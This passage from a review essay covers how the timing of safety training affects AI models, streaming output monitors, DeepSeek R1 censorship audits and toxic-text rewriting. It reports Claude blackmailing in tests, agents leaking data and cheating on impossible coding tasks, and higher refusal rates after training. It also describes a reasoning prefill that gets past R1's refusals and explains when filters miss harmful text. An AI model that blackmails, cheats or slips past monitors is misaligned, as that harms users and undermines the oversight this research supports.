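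The comparison has a serious confound, because models that started safety training earlier also trained on more safety data. A model given safety data from the start trained on the mixture containing it for all 600 billion tokens, while one given it from the 60% mark did so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, so timing must matter too. That rules out the simplest explanation, that more safety data is always better, but a moderate amount might work best regardless of when it is introduced. To separate timing from amount, they would have to give every model the same number of safety tokens and change only when those tokens appear. The variation they report under ordinary decoding comes from sampling each model's responses five times, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they pretrained the models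 again.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that stories about AI in the pretraining data caused Claude's blackmail. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a similar idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

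The researchers trained one model on ordinary data and another on data from which they had removed most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice. These documents made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option before any post-training.

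| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked just as well on questions without matching documents. The difference persisted after identical post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had been trained on text about good behaviour chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had been trained on ordinary data.

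The stories of bad behaviour had a less lasting effect, and post-training more than reversed it. Afterwards, the model trained on these stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target later.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the models were trained on the documents. In models that had not yet had post-training, adding the documents later changed behaviour more. After post-training, the model trained on documents about good behaviour throughout chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The first model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents and the second on only 500 million.

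This confound favours the early start, unlike the one in the study by Sam and colleagues, where the models with the most safety data often did worse under ordinary decoding. The early start had an advantage of only two percentage points with eleven times as much data, which is weak support for the idea that earlier training has a deeper effect. But even the later documents came before post-training, so the comparison can't show the effect of waiting until the model was a finished assistant.

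Choosing between two written options is also very different from deciding what to do with a company's email account. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for tests with tools, so they could measure only which written option a model preferred.

### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

OpenAI tested whether these effects would carry over to more realistic situations. Its researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, around 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about bad behaviour. They left a third copy untrained on either set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

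On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The order did not hold on tests that were less like the training documents. In five of seven chat tests, the model trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour got similar scores. The first did better on a blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

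Both models trained on the documents did at least as well on every chat test as the model that was not. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on text about alignment made the subject more prominent for the model, whether the AI in the text behaved well or badly. Scores on most of the chat tests also rose during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which had nothing to do with safety. This later training affected the scores more than the earlier choice between good and bad examples.

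The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. That makes the result easier to interpret but the experiment less like what a developer would do. Documents might mainly help a model learn the right lesson from later examples of good behaviour, which these models never saw. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that documents added earlier in pretraining might have had a more lasting effect.

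### Documents that change what later training teaches

Li and colleagues studied this combination of documents and later examples in their work on model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document like Claude's constitution. In their method, the model trains first on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then on conversations that comply with it.

Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. A model trained on these conversations might learn to prefer affordable things, or American things, or it might learn only a preference about cheese. The researchers first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both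 copies on the same conversations.

Afterwards, the first model preferred more affordable items when asked about art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Late training therefore did more than adjust wording, since conversations about cheese influenced opinions about economics. The effect depended on the text the model was trained on earlier, so neither stage explains the result by itself.

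This interaction is harder to find in other models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment as closely as they could with six models. They wanted to know whether documents and conversations together did more than the sum of their separate effects. For a trait T, such as a preference for affordable things, they calculated

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

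Suppose a model prefers the affordable option 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with only the documents, 45% with only the conversations, and 60% with both. The result is zero because the documents add 15 percentage points whether or not the conversations follow. A positive result would mean that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations.

Testing six models on two values gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the strongest effect for American values but none for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. In several models the documents shifted preferences by themselves, so a result of zero means only that the cheese training did not detectably add to whatever effect the documents had.

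The results on harmful behaviour have held up better. Li and colleagues measured how often models took harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data, in email-agent tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The training conversations were short and involved no tools, so they were very different from the tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68% | 54% |
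| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then these conversations | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves, they measured 3.3% and 10.7% for the combined training, close to the original figures.

Li and colleagues also kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar rate of harmful actions. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero without any documents. In that case, more late training could make up for the missing earlier stage, at least on this test. A harder test might still show a difference between training with and without the documents, because a rate near zero leaves little room for improvement.

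These comparisons vary whether a model is trained on the documents, but not when. They show that training on the documents and then on conversations can work very well. Showing that the order matters would require a comparison with training on the same documents after the conversations, or mixed in with them.

### What later training can undo

If early training has a deeper effect, it should survive later training towards different behaviour. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job in which a model acts as a dispatcher, assigning crews to trading voyages. Under the job's charter, dispatchers must choose crews by their qualifications and how recently they have had work, ignoring cost. A dispatcher who wants only to maximise profit would pick the cheapest crew.

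The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by picking the cheaper crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment also worked, but the effect was smaller. When 2% of the examples followed the charter, a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

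In conversation, the two charter-trained models still knew the rules about equally well and expressed similar support for them. The early documents had a lasting effect on what the model said about its values, while a few late examples changed its decisions. This is the opposite of what the argument about late correction predicts. An auditor who only interviewed the model would have found no sign of the change.

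Besides their timing, the late examples had the advantage of showing the model doing the exact job on which the researchers tested it, which is a more direct lesson than a document describing the job. Baines and colleagues found that worked examples also matter within the documents. The fine-tuning examples gave no guidance on two of the charter's rules, and reading about those rules raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with them from 19% to 53%. The documents helped less when the researchers replaced worked examples of these rules with general descriptions of the same length.

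Early training can still offer some protection. In the email agent test, Baines and colleagues reversed the lesson in 2% of the training conversations for Qwen2.5-32B. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents, compared with 65% in a model that was not. When they reversed it in 20% of the conversations, the rate reached 67% even with the documents, about the same as with ordinary instruction tuning.

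Reinforcement learning can override earlier training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a model a set of rules through documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking some of them. The model learned to break the rules where it was rewarded for doing so, but kept some of its earlier training in other situations.

Later training that merely leaves out safety is a milder threat. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, taught safety and general problem-solving together, before post-training. The model wrote notes on each request, covering its purpose, relevant knowledge and possible consequences, and used the same headings for a mathematics problem as for an attempt to steal a password. Training on about 200 million tokens of this material cut the success rate of harmful requests from 25–34%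 to 5–8% in three Qwen3 base models. The models kept most of this reduction through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that contained no safety data.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

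The difference in the amount of training material may explain part of this contrast. Zhao and colleagues used roughly forty times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, whose documents came to 5.12 million tokens. Amount also affects the comparison between documents and questions, because the version trained on answers learned from only 0.19 million tokens. The documents may have done better because there was so much more material in them, not because of their format.

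### Good behaviour learned late in training

The strongest evidence that late training can have broad effects comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations designed to reward good behaviour. They compared the result with a model trained on only the standard data, using the same amount of compute.

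The conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas such as health, law and engineering. In one, a manager wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes to make their lights look brighter for an important visitor. In a good answer, the model avoids a risky fleet-wide update and looks for a safer way to get a similar effect. Each conversation had its own criteria, so the reward depended on the advice itself and not just its tone.

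The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model became significantly worse on three. It improved on a test of deception during tool use, although the added conversations did not train it to use tools.

A narrower experiment, in which the added conversations were only about health, gives better evidence that the training carried over to other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Learning to give careful medical advice made the model less likely to cheat at programming, which is hard to describe as a change of wording. A model trained without any conversations about health or science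 also improved on health tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the conversations but changed the reward. A model rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions did not improve significantly on any of ten selected tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved significantly on seven. Both models saw the same conversations at the same stage, so the difference came from what the reward measured rather than from timing.

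Some of the improvement may reflect greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But among requests that both models answered, the trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. The gains were smaller on tests built from real user conversations, averaging 3.6 points, which suggests the overall figure overstates the benefit in ordinary use.

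The new behaviour also persisted through some attempts to remove it. When the researchers told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models still responded to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

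The evidence about later training is weaker. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model trained for good behaviour lost 0.08 on a test of general misalignment, while another model lost 0.36. But the other model had not been through this reinforcement learning stage, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

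The contrast between this success and OpenAI's disappointing result with documents doesn't show that late training is better, because the experiments differed in more than timing. The documents were mostly fictional scenarios about AI, and the models trained on them received no safety training afterwards, while the reinforcement learning used realistic requests and rewarded good answers to them. The two experiments also started from different models.

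### Timing compared with content, amount and variety

These studies give no general reason to start safety training as early as possible. Starting early helps if it changes what the model learns from later training, as the documents about affordability sometimes did. But it also leaves more later training that could weaken or reverse the lesson. Which effect is larger depends on what the later training contains.

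A late method can sometimes match an early one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to use midtraining to stop bad habits from spreading when a model later trains on risky advice. Midtraining reduced the average rate of misaligned answers from 41% to 17% on questions unlike that advice. Inoculation prompting, a later method, tells the model to misbehave during the harmful training so that it is less likely to do so without that instruction. It did about as well as midtraining on these questions and better on questions about risky advice.

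The content of the data has a clearer effect than its timing. The change of reward in OpenAI's experiment is the clearest example, but not every plausible improvement in content helps. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B twisted a set of rules to justify harm in 20% of cases, and that explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%. Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons for rules made little difference when later training rewarded breaking them. Good reasons may help a model apply its rules in new situations but not protect those rules from an opposing reward.

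The importance of variety is less clear. Training only on health conversations still improved behaviour in unrelated areas, so a developer may not need examples from every subject. But those conversations could involve many kinds of difficulty, such as admitting a mistake or giving unwelcome advice. A thousand health conversations about a single difficulty might not have had the same effect, and Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test this.

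For the hiring assistant, a sensible developer would therefore worry less about having missed pretraining than about the examples in the final stage. If those examples reward fair rankings, earlier documents about fairness might help the assistant treat people fairly in cases the examples don't cover. But the same documents may affect only how it talks about age if a few hundred of the examples reward it for picking the younger applicant.

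To test timing properly, researchers would train several copies of a model on the same amount of the same safety data at different points, from early pretraining to the end of post-training, and keep all other data the same. They would then measure how each model behaves as an agent, and put every model through the same further training to see how much of the safety training's effect survives. Sam and colleagues came closest for pretraining, but they did not hold the amount of safety data fixed or extend the comparison into post-training.

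## Filters that act during or after writing

An output filter leaves the model unchanged by design, so whether it is enough depends on where the harm is. If a chatbot writes instructions for making a poison and a filter deletes them before anyone reads them, no harm remains. But the model is still disposed to write them, and the filter has to catch them again the next time somebody asks.

If a filter misses 5% of harmful responses and its misses are independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful response (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real misses are probably not independent, since a filter that catches one answer will usually catch similar ones. An attacker would still have fewer chances to get a harmful answer past the filter if the model seldom wrote one.

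Nor can a filter on text undo an action, such as an invitation that the hiring assistant has already sent.

### Three kinds of filter

Traditional filters check the finished response, an approach that Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call full detection in *From Judgment to Interference*. They point out that a company using it must either delay every answer until the check is complete or show the text as the model writes it and withdraw any answer that fails. By the time an answer is withdrawn, the user may have read it.

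A streaming filter reads the response while the model is still writing. An ordinary filter, trained on complete responses, does this badly. One 7-billion-parameter filter that Li, Sheng and colleagues trained this way wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it read them whole, and 37% when it judged them token by token. They attribute the worse result to training, since the filter had never learned to judge fragments. Each new token also gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm.

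They therefore trained a monitor that scores every token. They labeled the training data by having a language model mark the harmful sentences, then using a simple rule to mark every content word in those sentences, such as a noun or a verb, as harmful. This method is crude, and Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in the *SingProbe Technical Report* that they found substantial noise when they inspected the labels by hand. Even so, the largest version of the monitor wrongly flagged only about 2% of harmless responses and missed only about 3% of harmful ones.

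The monitor doesn't have to stop a response at the first suspicious word. Under the "delay-k" rule, the software counts the tokens whose harm score c reaches a threshold θ. It stops the response at the first token i for which

Σ 1[c_j ≥ θ] ≥ k, summed over tokens j = 1, …, i

Suppose a recipe for a poison contains four tokens above the threshold, and first-aid advice about poisoning contains two. If k is 1 or 2, the rule stops both. If k is 3 or 4, it stops only the recipe, and if k is 5, it stops neither.

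The remaining design forecasts how harmful a partial response will become. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Those words aren't dangerous yet, so a filter that looks for the first harmful passage may let them through. The paper's filter, StreamGuard, instead uses the text so far to estimate the expected harm of the finished response. This expected harm is the quantity h_t in Young's theory of RLHF.

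To produce training targets, the researchers had four Llama and Qwen models each continue every partial response four times, and another model scored the 16 results for harm. If 12 of the 16 are fully harmful and the rest harmless, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target even when the response it came from was harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless. Once trained, StreamGuard gives its estimate without writing any continuations.

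### Missed harms and false alarms

Raising k in the delay-k rule makes the monitor stop fewer responses. As k grew, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses it caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

Those figures come from a dataset in which 44% of the responses are harmful, far more than in ordinary use. They imply that the strictest setting stopped about 15% of harmless responses and the most tolerant about 1.5%. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the same error rates apply.

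| | Strictest setting | Most tolerant setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses missed | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless responses stopped | about 15,000 | about 1,500 |

Even at the tolerant setting, most of the stopped responses would be harmless. Catching 80 more harmful responses means interrupting about 13,500 more users, which may be worthwhile for bomb instructions but probably not for rude language. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer support.

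On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after 18% of its tokens. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% of them within the first 30%. A filter for finished responses can act only after all the tokens have been generated. These percentages measure how much text the user is spared, but not how much harm came before the stop, because a response may be dangerous from its first line.

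Kavumba and colleagues tested filters on 813 unsafe responses, each labeled with the sentence where the harm began. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and it missed 4.9%. The strict version of a competing filter, which looks for the point where the text becomes unsafe, stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless responses chosen because they resembled unsafe ones.

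The advantage is real but small, and the test measures quick reaction better than forecasting. In 91% of the examples, the unsafe sentence is the first one. A filter can intervene in time in nearly all of these by reacting to a plainly harmful request and a compliant opening, so the result provides little evidence about answers that begin well and go wrong later.

The forecast also depends on which models wrote the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time when a single Llama model wrote them all, compared with 85.9% when a single Qwen model did. A company may want to monitor a different model, which could be more or less likely to turn back from harmful content. Using the most harmful continuation as the training target, instead of the average, raised on-time stops to 95.1% but also raised false alarms on the harmless lookalikes to 6.8%.

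### Reading the model's state while it writes

A filter that has access only to text has to infer what the model will do next. Cui and colleagues at Ant Group developed SingProbe, a small network that uses the model's internal states instead. At every token, it takes the states from three layers and estimates how harmful or inaccurate the response is. Because the model has already computed these states, SingProbe adds less than 0.5% to the time each token takes.

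The researchers tested whether the probe could predict unsafe text before it appeared. They took 500 requests with partial responses that were still safe, recorded the probe's score at the last safe token, and had the model continue each response eight times. About 2% of continuations became unsafe in the cases with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in those with the highest. The probe can't have been reacting to harmful text in the response, since there wasn't any yet. But like the probes for early decisions, it may have been relying on clues in the request, and the experiment has no text baseline to rule that out.

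A second experiment comes closer to showing that the score can guide a response. The researchers chose 16 partial responses that sometimes led to harm and sometimes didn't, and had the model write 24 different 64-token continuations of each. Discarding the half with the highest scores lowered the share of unsafe endings from about 76% to 53%, while discarding a random half barely changed it. Some of the discarded continuations may already have contained harmful text, so the improvement may partly come from detecting existing harm rather than predicting later harm.

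### Correcting medical answers midway

Discarding a response is wasteful when most of it is useful. For example, a medical answer may describe a condition correctly but recommend the wrong dose. Cui and colleagues built a version called SingProbe-Med that changes the model's choice of words only around the suspected error. They tested it on AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, without changing the model's weights.

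The monitor produces four scores. They estimate whether the current passage makes a medical claim that matters, whether the whole answer is heading towards a harmful conclusion, whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens, and whether an error has just become identifiable. The system intervenes when the passage matters and the overall risk is high. A moderate overall risk is enough if either of the last two scores is also high.

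The correcting part uses a second version of the model, which the researchers trained to give bad medical advice, such as wrong doses or drugs that are unsafe for a particular patient. While the intervention lasts, both versions score the possible next tokens, and the system combines the scores as

new score = (1 + α) × original model's score − α × bad adviser's score

Only tokens that the original model already ranks highly are eligible, so the bad adviser can't introduce words of its own.

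Suppose α = 2 and there are only two candidate doses. The original model scores the correct dose 2.0 and the wrong one 2.5, so it picks the wrong dose 62% of the time. The bad adviser scores them 1.0 and 3.0. The combined scores are 3 × 2.0 − 2 × 1.0 = 4.0 for the correct dose and 3 × 2.5 − 2 × 3.0 = 1.5 for the wrong one, so the system picks the correct dose 92% of the time. The bad adviser helps because it favors the wrong dose by 2.0 points, compared with the original model's 0.5.

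The researchers compared answers to the same questions with and without the intervention, and classified each answer as wrong, safe or uncertain. In one setting, each intervention ran until the system released it, while in another it ran for at most 64 tokens.

| Change in the answer | Until release | At most 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became safe or uncertain | 25.0% | 24.3% |
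| Wrong answers that became safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Safe answers that became wrong or uncertain | 1.8% | 2.5% |

About half of the improvement came from answers that became uncertain, which is better than a confident mistake but doesn't tell the patient what to take. Limiting the intervention to 64 tokens kept nearly all of the benefit, but this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the limit because the shorter intervention was also stronger (α = 3 instead of 2).

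Overall, 25.0% of wrong answers improved, compared with 30.3% of those where the system intervened. If the answers it left alone didn't change, it intervened in about 83% of all wrong answers, so detection was not the main obstacle. In most of the answers where it intervened, the model still made an error.

This might mean that the model had already committed to the wrong treatment, but there are simpler explanations. The bad adviser had learned only five kinds of error. AntAngelMed may also have lacked the relevant knowledge, in which case the correct dose would not have been among the eligible tokens and an earlier correction would not have helped.

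The experiment by Cui and colleagues shows that correcting an answer midway can change its substance. When a wrong answer became safe, its medical content had changed, and the rest of the answer followed from the new words. In risky answers, 55% of first interventions came no later than the point where the error became identifiable, and 45% came after it. If the later ones also repaired answers, then a correction can reverse a recommendation the model has begun to express. Cui and colleagues don't report repair rates separately for early and late interventions, and they didn't test whether the model had settled on a treatment before it wrote one, so the experiment doesn't show how often correction overturns a decision.

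It also shows why the timing of an intervention matters. When the researchers applied the correction to every token of every response, the model's score on competition mathematics fell from 66.7 to 60.0. When they used SingProbe-Med to trigger the correction, it never did so on those problems, and the score stayed at 66.7.

The protection lasts only as long as the company runs the monitor. Somebody who downloads the model without it gets the original disposition.

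A developer can correct the model itself by training it on a filter's judgements. Li, Sheng and colleagues used their monitor's token scores to decide which words DPO should penalise most in the rejected answers. In a small test, the resulting model was less harmful than one trained with ordinary DPO, but slightly less helpful on average (5.42 out of 10, compared with 5.61).

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's model

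In early 2025, users and journalists reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chat app would display part of an answer on a politically sensitive subject, then delete it and show a short refusal instead. A language model can only add tokens to a text, so other software must have deleted the text the model had generated. Full detection has this effect when a company shows text before the check is complete.

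DeepSeek also released the weights of R1, its reasoning model, so researchers could run it without the app. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1 often still didn't answer freely, so a filter in the app could not have been the only censor. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 left its reasoning section empty and wrote that Taiwan has always been part of China. When asked about Tiananmen Square, it again left the section empty and declined to answer.

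The researchers collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored 13.4% of the same questions. Because the researchers selected questions that R1 censored, any other model would probably score lower on them, so these figures do not show that R1 censors seven times as much as V3 in general.

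A new set of questions, 30 in each of 96 sensitive categories, gives a fairer measure of R1's censorship. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and more than 90% in 86 of them. Its lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

The web versions add a separate layer of filtering. Naseh and colleagues found that web chatbots often censored questions that the corresponding local models answered. The difference was clearest for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. The same refusal can therefore come from a model trained to refuse or from a filter that removed an answer the model had already given.

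### Topics that disappear between the reasoning and the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for a subtler kind of censorship, in which R1 reasons about a subject and then leaves it out of the answer. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. They used DeepSeek's API, so their results may include the effects of filters on the company's servers.

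Only 12 topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. For four of these, the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which clearly came from a filter, and for the other eight it returned nothing. For another 72 topics, or 11%, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none in the answer. These cases were most common for legal institutions, politics and history.

This is suggestive, but an answer can discuss a protest without naming it, so a missing keyword doesn't always mean the subject was left out. None of the 20 uncensored comparison topics showed the pattern, but with so few topics, that would happen about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same 11%.

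Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have said without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. Words such as "objective", "dimension" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's replies but not in R1's. The researchers see this as a sign that R1 avoids critical analysis. But V3 may simply have written a review of the reasoning because the prompt contained no question. The most frequent missing word in both groups of topics was the Chinese term for "review" or "comment", which fits that explanation. V3 also censors some of these subjects, so its replies are a poor standard for uncensored answers.

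The audit doesn't show whether training or a filter caused the omissions. A researcher could find out by running the downloaded model on the same topics and checking whether the omissions persist.

### Refusals that follow empty reasoning

The empty reasoning section suggests that R1 skipped the stage at which it might have reconsidered refusing. To test this, Naseh and colleagues began the reasoning for it with "Okay, the user is asking", a phrase R1 often uses for ordinary questions, and repeated the phrase if necessary. R1 then reasoned and answered in 97.9% of the 10,030 cases. In another 2%, it reasoned at length but still refused or gave a stock reply.

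The result resembles Qi and colleagues' finding that, after safety training, the first few tokens largely determined whether a model refused. It also counts against premise 3, that the decision doesn't depend on the text, because a few words at the start nearly always changed what R1 did, whatever it had decided before writing.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, ran the opposite experiment on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals followed empty reasoning, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included many short, harmless answers and some long ones that repeated the Chinese government's position. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

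Skipping the reasoning is therefore not enough to cause a refusal, though it did make the first word of a refusal relatively more likely, even on harmless questions. The most natural explanation is that a sensitive subject triggers both the empty reasoning and the refusal, and that reasoning, once it starts, tends to lead away from refusal. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two experiments used different models.

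The two teams also disagree about how much the Llama version censors. Naseh and colleagues found censorship on only 0.15% of their questions, while Rager and colleagues found refusals on subjects from Tibet to the pandemic. Rager's team used an automated search that started from sensitive topics the model had listed and kept those the model refused at least half the time. This kind of search can find forbidden subjects that a fixed list of questions misses, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into them.

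### A hidden commitment or a rule about what to say

When a subject appears in R1's reasoning but not in its answer, this suggests that R1 has information about events it won't discuss. Having that information isn't enough to show that the model holds one view and states another.

R1's behaviour in other tasks suggests that its censorship follows a rule about answering questions, and so depends on the form of the request as well as its subject. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had been censored in China, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship. If R1 had a general disposition to suppress these subjects, it should have left things out of its summaries too.

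A model's refusals also seem not to reflect distinctions that the model can make. Research on Chinese social media, which Qiu and colleagues cite, found that censors tolerate much criticism of the government but remove posts that could mobilise people. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested whether models apply this distinction. DeepSeek's model labelled an item as not mobilising in 211 cases, but refused to discuss the item in 74 of them (35%). The study concludes that the refusal takes effect after "an intact classifier", meaning that the model recognises the difference but refuses regardless. This pattern held for three of the four models. For the fourth, Doubao, the block appeared to come at the labelling stage. The study presents the contrast as exploratory and reports no significance tests. A model might also refuse an item for reasons other than its power to mobilise.

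Models from outside China also refuse requests on particular subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's refusals in both English and Chinese concentrated on subjects sensitive in China, while those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 centred on American political figures, especially Joe Biden. Few people would infer from this that GPT-4.1 has a hidden opinion of Biden.

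Developers can install such a rule with very little training. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and its math and science scores barely fell. It also censored sensitive subjects that the 30 examples didn't cover, so it had learned more than a set of fixed replies.

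A rule against answering can be more than superficial, because whether the model answers is what matters to someone who wants to know what happened in 1989. R1's stock answers do more than omit information. They assert the government's position as fact. To find out whether R1 is committed to those assertions, a researcher could give it tasks that depend on them without asking about them, such as planning a delivery that has to clear customs between Taiwan and the mainland. If R1 handled the border correctly, that would suggest it was only reciting its stock answer. None of the audits includes such a test.

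One attempt to remove the censorship gives some evidence that it can survive a late correction. The American company Perplexity trained versions of R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored subjects and released the result as R1-1776. Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version and found that it discussed these subjects freely at its normal precision. When they compressed its weights to 8-bit form, as companies often do to save memory, it again refused to discuss ten groups of sensitive topics. Perplexity's service had been running the compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by April 2025.

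Compression rounds each weight to a nearby value. If the extra training had changed many weights only slightly, rounding could have cancelled enough of those changes to bring the old refusals back. The correction had changed the model's behavior, not just its wording, but compression, a routine engineering step, was enough to undo part of it.

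## Rewriting toxic text with a second model

A filter that deletes a whole message can discard useful content. If a customer complains to an online shop about a late delivery and calls the staff idiots, deleting the message also deletes the complaint. A second model could instead remove the insult and pass on the rest.

Researchers call rewriting toxic text to make it inoffensive "text detoxification". Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, describe a competition in which systems rewrote toxic sentences in 15 languages. In one German example, a vulgar remark about a bad year becomes "Was für ein schlechtes Jahr" ("What a bad year"). The people who wrote the reference answers had to make each sentence inoffensive while keeping as much of its content as possible. They could delete words only when they found no neutral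 way to rephrase them.

Detoxification is therefore meant to be a surface correction. If the customer's complaint is still there afterwards, the system has done its job.

Whether that is enough depends on what else the rewrite leaves unchanged. Suppose a manager writes that older applicants are useless with computers, and a rewriter changes this to "Older applicants may need extra support with technology". The manager's opinion probably stays the same, and the message survives in politer words, so a colleague who reads it may still reject an older applicant. If the hiring assistant wrote the original sentence, it is still disposed to write similar ones. A rewrite can change the message without changing the opinion or disposition behind it, so measuring one gives little evidence about the others.

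### How the competition scored rewrites

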